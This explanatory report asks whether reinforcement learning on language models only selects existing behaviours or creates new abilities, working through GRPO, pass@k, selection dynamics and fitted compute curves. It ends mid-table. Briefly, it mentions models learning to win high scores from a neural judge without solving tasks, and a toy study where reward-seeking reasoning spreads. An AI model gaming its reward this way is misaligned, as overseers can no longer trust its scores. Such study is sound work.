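# Does continued improvement with more reinforcement learning show that language models have no fixed capability ceiling?

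## What does it mean to say that reinforcement learning only selects what a model can already do?

Given any stretch of text, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). For models that solve mathematics problems or write software, one of the later training stages is reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks that a computer can mark. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Accuracy often keeps rising for thousands of rounds.

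Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model abilities it lacked or only selects, meaning that it changes how often the model shows behaviours it already had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes RL as a widely favoured path toward models that improve continuously. But if RL only selected, it would eventually run out of behaviours to select.

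### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining as the first stage, in which a network with random parameters learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that prediction can require other skills, since continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 takes a grasp of multi-digit multiplication. Many developers then add supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a curated set of example answers.

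The base model is the model before RL begins. It may already have been fine-tuned after pretraining, in which case anything it learned from fine-tuning counts as something it could already do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used raw pretrained models as base models in mathematics but fine-tuned ones in programming.

During RL the model produces rollouts, which are complete sampled attempts at a problem, and a checker scores them. In mathematics the checker compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model trained with RL directly after pretraining. Each step, or update of the model's parameters, used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3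 million rollouts. Fixed rules rewarded correct answers and correct formatting. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network as judge because models under long training tend to find ways to get high scores from such a judge without solving the task.

### One update, with sixteen attempts at one problem

R1-Zero learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The "policy" is the model itself, treated as a rule for choosing the next token. An older method, PPO, trains an additional network to estimate how well the model is likely to do. GRPO drops that network and compares each of the model's attempts at a problem with its other attempts at the same problem.

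Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and 4 reach the right answer. The checker gives those 4 a reward of 1 and the other 12 a reward of 0. The group's mean reward is 0.25 and its standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each attempt then receives an "advantage", which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

- correct attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

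The procedure adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of a correct attempt more probable in their context, with weight 1.73, and the tokens of a wrong attempt less probable, with weight 0.58. The total upward weight (4 × 1.73) balances the total downward weight (12 × 0.58). Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a muddled line in a correct solution is reinforced as strongly as the decisive one. Clipping limits the change by removing the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value. A KL penalty, which some developers leave out, also limits it by penalizing distance from a reference model's output probabilities. The updated model then makes new attempts.

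The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO usually takes far more samples per problem than other methods do, because the value of each attempt depends entirely on the other attempts in its group. Shao and colleagues drew 64 per problem. Rarer successes get larger advantages. If only 1 of the 16 attempts had been correct, its advantage would have been 3.87. But if all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward signal. Wang and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of the method. The same happens when all 16 succeed. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 will contain no successes about 98% of the time.

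The mechanical argument for the selection account is that reward can strengthen only what the model has already produced. This does not settle the matter, because each update changes parameters that all answers to all problems share. Strengthening one solution therefore also shifts the probability of others, including some the model has never sampled.

### Two ways of counting success

Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled attempt is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Test scores average these over a set of problems. If a model solves a given problem with probability p per attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises whenever p rises. Over several problems the averages can move in opposite directions. Take a test with two problems, A and B:

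| | Chance per attempt on A | Chance per attempt on B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 40% | 2% | 21% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 95% | 0.01% | 47.5% | 51.3% |

Pass@1 has more than doubled while pass@256 has roughly halved. The trained model solves A almost every time but almost never produces the approach that used to solve B once in fifty tries. Coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once within a stated number of attempts, has fallen. Yue and colleagues use pass@k at large k to probe what a model can do at all, as opposed to what it usually does. This measure is weaker in mathematics, where faulty reasoning can produce the right number and more attempts make a lucky answer more likely. Code that must pass a full set of tests leaves much less room for guessing. Researchers have long disagreed about how often real training runs follow the pattern in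 the table, and the report covers that dispute later.

### Mode selection and answer reweighting

The selection account comes in two forms. One, which might be called mode selection, starts from the variety of the pretraining text. That text includes work by careful mathematicians, work by careless students, and computer code. A model that predicts this text gives some probability to each way of answering, or mode, and RL then shifts probability toward a competent one.

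Marks and colleagues apply the idea to the character of AI assistants. In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, pretraining teaches a distribution over personas, and each later training example acts as evidence, raising the weight of the personas that would have answered that way and lowering the weight of the rest. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the idea that models inherit traits from pretraining. Directions in a model's internal activity that strengthen or weaken a trait form early in pretraining and still steer the model after all later training. Both works concern character traits, however, not mathematical skill. Marks and colleagues also leave room for new capabilities, such as the syntax for calling Anthropic's software tools, which a model learns after pretraining because no persona in the pretraining text knew it.

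*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly for mathematics. The researchers pretrained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what text the models had seen. The pretraining data for one model with 150 million parameters included three collections of worked problems, two with solutions as code (TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1) and one with solutions in ordinary prose (OpenMathInstruct2). The researchers then ran RL on grade-school word problems. During the first pass through these problems, the model's answers converged on the TinyGSM style and pass@1 made its largest gain. Pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end. Models usually converged on the style that was most accurate at the start, but not always. One model pretrained with more OpenMathInstruct1 data settled on that style even though its TinyGSM answers had initially been more accurate.

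Zhao and colleagues also pretrained a model on TinyGSM alone, which left RL no other dataset's style to select. RL still improved the model. Selection among broad styles therefore cannot explain all of the gain, even in this simple setting, and something must also have changed within the style.

Answer reweighting, the other form of the account, is consistent with that. In this form, RL selects individual answers to each problem. The base model already gives a correct solution some probability, and RL raises it. Shao and colleagues took this view when they introduced GRPO. They applied RL to a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and found that it improved the majority vote over many samples but not pass@k. They concluded that RL was promoting correct answers the model could already produce. Yue and colleagues extended the claim to many models and algorithms, arguing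 that the base model's sampling distribution already contains the reasoning paths of its RL-trained successor.

The two forms of selection have different limits. If a model's best mode is right 60% of the time, choosing that mode every time can raise the model's accuracy to at most 60%. Answer reweighting could raise it further, up to the share of problems on which the model ever samples a correct solution during training.

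Real models seem to mix the two. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates the choice of a strategy from its execution. It compares Qwen3-14B-Base with the same model after RL on mathematics, using 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct solution routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as expected if RL selects among existing routes. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a route that appeared in none of the 16 base answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of novelty, because a route that the base model takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

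### The rival view

*DeepSeek-R1* is the best-known statement of the view that RL builds abilities. Over R1-Zero's training, pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer and began to include checking, backtracking and trying other approaches. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesized that human examples of reasoning might limit the model's exploration, and it describes these habits as emerging from RL. But their spread during training doesn't show whether RL created them or made more common what the base model already did occasionally.

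The rival view draws on the precedent of game-playing programs. AlphaGo, which learned Go partly by playing against itself, found a move in a 2016 match that expert players had not expected. In a conference talk on their paper, Yue and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this precedent applies to language models. The space of possible texts is vastly larger than the space of Go games, and a language model begins RL with strong tendencies from pretraining. The model needs these tendencies to earn any reward, but they also keep its exploration close to what it already does.

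On a mixed view, RL can consolidate a new ability once something else has supplied it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* proposes a method of this kind, in which a teacher gives guidance on problems at or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, and RL then makes the new patterns reliable. Success with such a method would show that the limit can move, but not that reward alone can move it, because the teacher adds outside information.

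### Three things called a ceiling

Much of the disagreement turns on the word "ceiling", which writers use for three different things.

One meaning of "ceiling" is the plateau, the level at which pass@1 flattens as training goes on. Wang and colleagues use the word this way when they describe an "asymptotic performance ceiling" in curves fitted to RL runs. A plateau depends on the base model and on the rest of the training set-up, including the problems, the algorithm and the length limit on answers.

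Another ceiling is coverage at a given number of attempts, k. It depends on k and on how the tester samples the attempts, so a claim about it means little unless it specifies both. Yue and colleagues regard 128 or 1,024 attempts as realistic.

The last is the support, meaning the set of answers to which the model gives any probability above zero. A language model ordinarily gives every token some probability, so its support contains practically every text that fits within the length limit. Many samplers discard the least likely tokens, which puts some answers out of reach, but a tester can switch that setting off. As Yue and colleagues concede, with an astronomically large k, even random sampling of tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. It is therefore true that RL never leaves the base model's support, but this rules out almost no answers.

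In the example of problems A and B, pass@1 went up, coverage at 256 attempts went down, and the support stayed the same. The trained model has only a 0.01% chance of solving B on each attempt, but it would almost certainly solve it at least once in 100,000 attempts. People who say that RL "raised the ceiling" and people who say that it "lowered the ceiling" could both be describing this model correctly.

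### The argument from learning curves

The case against selection from continued improvement has this structure:

1. If RL only selects among things the base model can already do, pass@1 must flatten at a level that the base model's behaviour determines.
2. In published training runs, pass@1 does not flatten at that level.
3. Therefore selection is not the whole story.

The argument is valid, so any dispute is about its premises. The first premise requires a specific version of the account behind it. Mode selection implies a ceiling that a researcher could estimate from the base model, whereas selection from the full support implies no ceiling below 100%, so no curve could contradict it. Speed also matters, because slow selection can look like open-ended growth throughout the period observed. The evidence here is theoretical and consists of derivations of the curve that pure selection would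 produce, including one by Cheng and colleagues.

The evidence for the second premise comes from fitted curves of performance against RL compute (the computation used for RL) and records of runs that lasted thousands of steps. Measurements of answer length are also relevant, because a model that writes longer answers uses more computation on each attempt, and this may explain part of the improvement.

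Researchers have also tested the conclusion without using learning curves. In many-sample comparisons, they check whether the trained model solves problems that the base model misses even with hundreds of attempts. In controlled experiments, they use tasks on which the base model's success rate is zero or close to it.

A model that gains new abilities through RL may still level off, so new abilities alone don't show that language models have no fixed capability ceiling. The most direct evidence on that question comes from experiments that change the model or the training recipe and then measure how the plateau changes.

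## What learning curve would selection alone produce?

The case against selection depends on its first premise, that selection must make pass@1 flatten at a level set by the base model's behaviour. How high that level is and how soon a run reaches it depend on what RL selects. If RL selects among a few broad modes, pass@1 usually flattens early, often well below 100%. But pass@1 can climb steadily over several tenfold increases in compute, without flattening below 100%, if RL selects among individual answers.

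### Choosing among whole modes

As an illustration, take a base model with three modes. It uses a careless mode 60% of the time, with 20% accuracy, an ordinary mode 30% of the time, with 50% accuracy, and a careful mode 10% of the time, with 70% accuracy. Pass@1 is the weighted average:

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34

If RL can change the weights of the modes but not their accuracies, pass@1 cannot exceed 0.70, the accuracy of the best mode, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest component. This limit holds for any algorithm and any length of training.

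*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a real model that behaves this way. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model, on equal numbers of answers from two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions correctly when they were labelled A and refused when they were labelled B. "Bob" did the reverse. RL on A-labelled questions then raised the probability of Alice from about 0.5 to 1. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the 65.1% the model scored before any of this training, so the gain stopped at roughly the selected mode's existing skill level. Accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. Because the researchers had trained both modes into the model, the experiment shows that RL can work purely by selecting a mode, but not that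 it usually does.

The bound also needs each mode's accuracy to stay fixed. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) tested this on arithmetic puzzles and harder mathematics problems. The researchers sorted answers into reasoning patterns, then had the models continue from partial answers in each pattern to measure how often it succeeded. After RL, the models used the more successful patterns more often. The success rates of individual patterns sometimes stayed nearly the same, most clearly in a puzzle about reaching a target number by adding and subtracting given numbers. Their theory assumes constant rates, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Zhao and colleagues' model with only one style of solution is a clear exception to that assumption, because RL still improved it.

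The limit is higher if the model can use a different mode for each problem. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the same three modes have these accuracies on a test that is half algebra and half geometry:

| Mode | Algebra | Geometry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Ordinary | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Careful | 60% | 80% | 70% |

Using the careful mode throughout gives 70%. Using the ordinary mode for algebra and the careful mode for geometry gives 85%. In general, the limit is the best mode's accuracy on each problem, averaged over all problems. A researcher could estimate it before RL starts, but the estimate depends on how finely they divide the modes.

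### How soon mode selection levels off

The simplest model of the speed is the replicator equation from evolutionary theory. A mode's weight w grows in proportion to its current size and to the gap between its accuracy a and the current average accuracy ā:

dw/dt = w × (a − ā)

*The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) derives the same equation for a population whose members copy the more successful types more often. In the equation's solution, each mode's weight at time t is proportional to its starting weight times e^(a × t), where a is the mode's accuracy. The mode with the highest accuracy therefore ends up with nearly all the weight.

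Plain policy gradient, the basic form of RL, works on the scores (logits) that a softmax function turns into probabilities. In this method it is the score, not the weight, that changes at the rate w × (a − ā), so a rare mode has a second disadvantage. Its score moves slowly, and each change in score has little effect on its small weight. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software framework for RL in games, points out that replicator-style updates lack this weighting by current probability. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that they match the "natural" policy gradient, which corrects for the effect of the softmax. Applied to the three-mode illustration, the two rules give these values of pass@1:

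| Time | Replicator equation | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 34% |
| 1 | 37% | 35% |
| 10 | 63% | 44% |
| 100 | 70% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 70% |

Time here means the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. The two rules have different time scales, so the columns can be compared for the shape of improvement but not its speed. Under either rule, nearly all of the improvement occurs within a hundredfold increase in compute, and the next tenfold increase adds at most about a point.

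Plain policy gradient starts slowly because the ordinary mode's score initially rises faster than the careful mode's. The careful mode is more accurate, but the model samples it less often. With average accuracy at 0.34, the ordinary mode's score rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.048, compared with 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 for the careful mode. The ordinary mode's score stops rising only when average accuracy reaches 50%, at about time 19.

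Chen and colleagues call this an entanglement stage. They prove that if the base model's overall accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best one, the best pattern takes over and the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. If the second-best pattern is more accurate than the base model overall, their upper bound on the time needed to escape the stage may grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern becomes rarer. The actual delay can be much shorter, as in the illustration.

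A rare best mode can also produce a false plateau. If the careful mode had started with a weight of 0.0001, pass@1 under plain policy gradient would have stayed near 50% for well over 10,000 time units before rising toward 70%. Mode selection can therefore produce a flat stretch followed by a second rise, as long as the second rise stays below the bound.

A KL penalty of strength b changes where the process ends. Chen and colleagues show that the best policy under the penalty multiplies each pattern's original weight by e^(a/b) and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The replicator process reaches these same weights at time 1/b. In the illustration, pass@1 would finish at 63% with b = 0.1 and at essentially 70% with b = 0.001, which Chen and colleagues give as a typical value.

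### Choosing among single answers

If the modes are divided finely enough, each contains a single complete answer and has an accuracy of either 0 or 1. The bound is then 100% on every problem for which the base model gives any probability to a correct answer. Selecting among modes this fine is answer reweighting, and only the KL penalty can keep its optimum below 100%.

Training with the penalty maximizes the success rate minus b times the KL distance from the reference model. The optimum multiplies the probability of every answer by e^(reward/b) and rescales. A correct answer has a reward of 1, so RL multiplies its probability by e^(1/b). A wrong answer has a reward of 0, so its multiplier is 1. If p is the original success rate, the final success rate is

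p × e^(1/b) / (p × e^(1/b) + 1 − p)

With the penalty, RL can multiply the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by at most e^(1/b). This puts a ceiling on the success rate for each problem, and the ceiling differs sharply between problems. At b = 0.1, the maximum multiplier is about 22,000. A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts would finish at a success rate of about 69%, while one that it solves once in 100 million attempts would finish at about 0.02%.

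The ceiling is easy to raise, however. Halving b to 0.05 squares the multiplier, which brings the final success rate on the one-in-100-million problem to about 83%. Replacing the reference model with the trained model and continuing at b = 0.1 has the same effect, because the odds can grow by another factor of 22,000. At b = 0.001 the multiplier has more than 400 digits. With no penalty the multiplier has no limit, so any success rate above zero can approach 100%, and the account then predicts only how fast the rate rises.

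### The wait for rare answers

Take a single problem with success rate p, no KL penalty and plain policy gradient. Apart from a constant factor, the success rate changes as

dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]²

One factor of p(1 − p) appears because a model that rarely succeeds has few successes to learn from. The other appears because a given change in score barely changes a very small probability. Cheng and colleagues reach the same equation for the probability of choosing a valid strategy, with an additional factor for the KL penalty.

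While p is small, dp/dt is approximately p², so the success rate stays low until about time 1/p₀, where p₀ is the starting probability. That is about 100 time units for a starting probability of 1%, and about a million for one in a million. The success rate then rises abruptly. If it starts at 1%, it stays below 10% until time 95 and passes 90% by time 122.

GRPO's group-normalized rewards shorten the wait. Dividing by their standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), changes the equation to

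dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]^1.5

With normalization, the wait is about 2/√p, so a one-in-a-million answer takes 2,000 time units instead of a million. This holds only if the groups are large enough to contain some successes. When successes are much rarer than one per group, a lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87 however small p is, so the wait is again proportional to 1/p, though nearly four times shorter than without normalization.

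These equations also average over every answer the model could give, whereas a training run learns only from the answers it samples. Under the replicator equation, a one-in-a-million answer reaches 50% in about 14 time units, because the time this takes grows with the logarithm of 1/p. But in a training run, finding the first success takes about 1/p attempts on average, whatever the update rule. With 16 attempts per visit, that means 62,500 visits to the same problem, and R1-Zero's entire training lasted 10,400 steps.

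### How selection can give a long log-linear climb

A training set contains many problems, and their waiting times differ. As an illustration, suppose that the base model's success rates lie evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^-6 and 10^-1. One fifth of the problems then fall between 10^-2 and 10^-1, another fifth between 10^-3 and 10^-2, and so on. Pass@1 starts at 0.9%. By time t, plain policy gradient has lifted the problems whose starting rates were above about 1/t:

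| Time | Starting rates lifted so far | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 10^-2 | about 20% |
| 1,000 | above 10^-3 | about 40% |
| 10,000 | above 10^-4 | about 60% |
| 100,000 | above 10^-5 | about 80% |
| 1,000,000 | above 10^-6 | about 100% |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 20 points, although the model only produces answers to which it already gave some probability. Over the first three tenfold increases, the curve would look like a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with no sign of a limit. The base model's coverage at 1,024 attempts would be about 45% on these problems, and the trained model's pass@1 would overtake it at around time 1,800 and keep rising. A run whose pass@1 exceeds that coverage can therefore still be consistent with answer reweighting.

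The straight line depends on the assumption that starting rates are evenly spread. More generally, pass@1 at time t is roughly the share of problems with starting rates above 1/t. If most problems had similar starting rates, the curve would be flat, then steep, then flat again. This makes the account partly testable, because a researcher could estimate the starting rates by drawing many samples from the base model, then predict which problems will improve and in what order.

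With group normalization and sufficiently large groups, the same spread gives about 40 points per tenfold increase in compute, and improvement ends after about two and a half tenfold increases. Both versions assume a constant learning rate, regular training on every problem, no KL penalty or clipping, and equal compute for every update. They also assume that learning one problem doesn't affect the others.

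The last assumption, that learning one problem has no effect on any other, is the least realistic. If it were true, RL would not improve accuracy on test problems outside the training set, which is where researchers usually look for progress. A selection account meant to explain test scores therefore has to include some effect of learning one problem on others.

### Strategies that carry over between problems

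In Cheng and colleagues' theory, the model picks strategies from a finite library that all problems share. The theory represents each problem as a fixed list of numbers, its "features", and RL trains the model to turn these features into strategy probabilities. The overlap c between two problems measures how much a change in one problem's strategy scores carries over to the other.

Their Theorem 4.1 gives the size of that carry-over. If training multiplies the odds of one strategy over another by F on one problem, it multiplies those odds by F^c on a new problem, where c is the overlap between the two problems. With an overlap of 0.5, for example, a hundredfold change on the training problem becomes a tenfold change on the new one. If there are several training problems, their effects multiply.

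This can greatly shorten the wait for rare answers. Suppose a strategy solves both an easy training problem and a hard one, and the model chooses it 10% of the time on the easy problem but once in a million times on the hard one. Training on the easy problem raises the strategy's probability there to 99%, which multiplies its odds by 891. If the overlap is 1 and there is only one competing strategy, the model will now choose the right strategy on the hard problem about once in 1,100 attempts. A second easy problem with the same effect would raise that to about 44%. This could all happen before the model has ever succeeded on the hard problem, so the waiting time of 1/p does not apply to problems that share strategies with easier ones.

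The theorem also describes where training ends when the KL penalty is extremely small. On a new problem, the model keeps only the strategies with the most support from the training problems, each weighted by its overlap, and it keeps those strategies in the same proportions as the base model. Suppose the base model chooses strategies X, Y and Z with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, training favours Y and Z equally, and only Z works on the new problem. The chance of choosing Z rises from 1% to 10% and stays there, however long training continues. If only X works instead, the chance of choosing a working strategy falls from 90% to zero. Strategy selection can therefore produce a plateau far below 100% on test problems even as training accuracy approaches 100%.

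Chen and colleagues study only the training problems and keep each pattern's success rate fixed. Cheng and colleagues let RL improve both the selection and the execution of a strategy, so their theory does not cover mode selection alone. In their model, execution on training problems becomes nearly perfect as the KL penalty shrinks, but their formula for accuracy on new problems assumes that execution does not change.

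Cheng and colleagues assume a fixed library of strategies and frozen features, so RL in their theory can neither add a strategy nor change how the model represents a problem. Training a real network usually changes its internal representations too. They also assume that the training problems do not overlap, though they state that the analysis extends to a weaker condition. Their theorem therefore shows how much of the improvement reweighting could explain, but it cannot rule out other causes.

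Work on how RL shapes a model's behaviour has identified two influences on which strategy wins. The first is how common each strategy is at the start. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, and Barzdukas and colleagues prove a version for fixed modes, in which the more common of two equally good modes pulls further ahead under plain policy gradient. The second is how much learning from one answer affects the probability of another. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) includes a term for this effect in its replicator-like equation, which it uses to study how rich-get-richer dynamics can make a model's strategies collapse.

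The other influence is breadth. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study reward-seeking reasoning, where a model thinks explicitly about what will earn reward. More diverse training can make this reasoning dominant even if it starts out rarer, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. If the same holds for mathematical strategies, selection could also produce late gains when a broad method, reinforced by many kinds of problem, overtakes narrower ones.

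### Scaling curves from strategy selection

Cheng and colleagues also ask why two simple formulas fit accuracy against RL compute so well. The log-linear formula adds a constant amount for each tenfold increase in compute C. The log-sigmoid formula bends toward an upper level A:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the lower level, C_mid is the compute at which accuracy is halfway between R₀ and A, and B controls how sharply the curve bends.

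Their derivation considers a single training problem, starting at a point in the run when the execution of strategies has stopped changing. At that point, all valid strategies are as likely as each other, and so are all invalid ones. From there, only the total probability of choosing a valid strategy changes, following the equation for dp/dt above as the KL penalty becomes negligible. Theorem 4.1 converts this probability into accuracy on test problems that share features with the training problem. As the probability of a valid strategy goes from a to b, some log-sigmoid curve matches test accuracy with an error of order (b − a)² (Theorem 6.1). The same is true of some log-linear curve (Theorem 6.2).

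Halving the stretch therefore divides the error limit by about four. The main text gives limits below 1% for stretches of up to 30 percentage points. But for a 30-point stretch from 65% to 95%, an example in the appendix gives limits of about 4.9 points for the log-sigmoid curve and 1.75 points for the log-linear one.

These results support selection less than they may appear to. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, with an error that shrinks at the same rate, so a process that created new strategies could satisfy the same kind of theorem. The results also don't explain a straight line over several tenfold increases in compute. In the earlier example with a 1% starting rate, accuracy went from 10% to 90% while compute rose by only 28%. A long straight line requires many problems or strategies with different waiting times, as in the illustration with evenly spread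 rates. Cheng and colleagues present the formulas as local approximations. Their fits to real training runs belong with the evidence on compute curves.

### Separating selection from other changes

The Price equation measures selection without assuming that it is the only cause of change. George Price developed the equation in the early 1970s to describe changes in gene frequency. It splits the change in a population's average into a part from shifts in how common each type is and a part from changes within the types.

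In the three-mode illustration, suppose RL ends with the ordinary mode at 10% and the careful mode at 90%, and the careful mode's accuracy has risen from 70% to 80%. Pass@1 has then risen from 34% to 77%, a gain of 43 points. Mode selection can explain only the 34 points that come from the shift in weights, and the other 9 come from improvement within the careful mode. This split depends on how the researcher defines the modes, since an apparent improvement within one mode may be a shift between finer ones.

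*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to track traits that become more or less common during training even though the reward does not target them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related method, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers, whose main concern is misaligned behaviour, tested it on several RL set-ups. Such methods can explain why a trait spreads, but they don't by themselves set a limit on accuracy.

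### What would contradict each form of selection

The forms of the account differ in where they place the limit on pass@1 and in which observations would contradict them:

| What RL selects | Limit on pass@1 | Observation that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| One mode for all problems, with fixed accuracy in each mode | The best mode's average accuracy | Pass@1 above that level, or higher accuracy within a mode |
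| A mode for each problem, with fixed accuracy in each mode | The best mode's accuracy on each problem, averaged over problems | Pass@1 above that average, or higher accuracy within a mode on the same problem |
| Single answers, with KL penalty b and an unchanged reference model | Odds of success on each problem multiplied by e^(1/b) | A lasting increase in the odds by more than that factor |
| Single answers, with no KL penalty and each problem learned separately | 100% wherever training samples a success | Gains on a problem before its first sampled success, or on problems outside the training set |
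| Strategies from a fixed library that problems share | On new problems, the share of valid strategies among those that training favours, if execution is perfect | Success through a strategy that is not in the base model's library |
| Any answer with a probability above zero | 100% | None: every pass@1 curve is compatible with it |

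## What do the fitted compute curves show, and can they reveal a ceiling?

The case against selection also needs its second premise, that pass@1 in real training runs does not flatten at the level set by the base model's behaviour. To look for flattening, researchers measure accuracy at intervals during a run, plot it against RL compute and fit a formula to the points. In one run of 100,000 GPU-hours, accuracy flattened at about 64.5%. Many shorter runs end while accuracy is still rising, and their estimated ceilings depend largely on the formula the researchers chose.

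### The ScaleRL study

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to compare ways of running RL on language models. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters that had already been through supervised fine-tuning on examples of step-by-step reasoning, so it could write long solutions before RL began.

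The problems came from Polaris-53K, a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers set aside 1,000 of them at random and trained repeatedly on the rest. Every 100 steps, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times, and the share of correct answers gave an estimate of pass@1. With 16,000 answers per evaluation, the standard error from sampling is at most 0.4 percentage points.

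The researchers combined the best choices from their comparisons into a recipe called ScaleRL. Like GRPO, it scores each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem. It has no KL penalty, so it avoids the ceiling that such a penalty puts on each problem. It skips problems on which the attempts in a group all succeed or all fail, and it permanently drops any problem the model has solved in at least 90% of its attempts. When the model's reasoning runs too long, the system inserts a sentence saying that time is up, which forces the model to answer.

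The formula is the log-sigmoid that Cheng and colleagues later tried to derive from strategy selection:

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. As before, A is the plateau, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain is reached, and B controls the steepness. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81 times as much compute if B is 1, and nine times as much if B is 2. The plateau applies to a fixed model and fixed training data.

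Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because accuracy rises steeply during the first pass through the problems and, in less stable set-ups, can level off early for a while. They tried every value of A from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005 with each of 100 values of C_mid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. They found the best B for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

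### The 100,000 GPU-hour run

The longest run trained the 8B model for 7,400 steps. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated it to the next 50,000, where the measurements followed the prediction closely. The fit gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours.

These values show how far along its curve the run was at each point. At 50,000 GPU-hours, (10,909 / 50,000)^1.70 is about 0.075, so the share of the total gain already made was 1 / 1.075, or 93%. The same calculation for other amounts of compute gives:

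| GPU-hours | Share of the fitted gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% |

Accuracy does flatten as compute grows. Between 5,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the fitted curve rises by 72% of the total gain. If accuracy had kept rising at that rate for each tenfold increase in compute, doubling the compute again to 100,000 GPU-hours would have added another 22% of the total gain. The fitted curve rises by less than 5% over that doubling, and the measurements matched it.

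The second half of the run was a fairly easy forecasting test, however. Even if accuracy had started from zero, 5% of the gain would be only about 3 percentage points. The study's other forecasts also began late. In the standard ScaleRL runs, the researchers fitted the first 8,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 16,000. By the values reported for that recipe (B = 1.92, C_mid = 2,542), the model had made 90% of its gain before the forecast began. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, they fitted 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000, and the fitted curve was again 90% complete when the forecast began. These successes show that a curve that has already bent will keep levelling off as the formula predicts. They are much weaker evidence that fitting the rising part of a curve would give the right plateau.

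The forecasts also held only for recipes that stayed stable. A GRPO recipe in the same study became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, and no smooth curve predicts such a breakdown.

The long run is good evidence of a plateau near 0.645 for that model, those problems and that recipe. In slides for a 2026 conference, Khatri and colleagues conclude that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling. That conclusion follows where the curve has visibly flattened, but for a run that stopped earlier, it depends on the fitted value of A.

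### How the formula affects the ceiling

Studies of pretraining usually fit a power law, which in this setting would be R(C) = A − D / C^B, where D is a constant. Khatri and colleagues fitted both formulas to the long run, over different ranges of compute:

| Formula | GPU-hours used in the fit | Fitted plateau A |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1,500 to 50,000 | 0.645 |
| Sigmoid | 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.645 |
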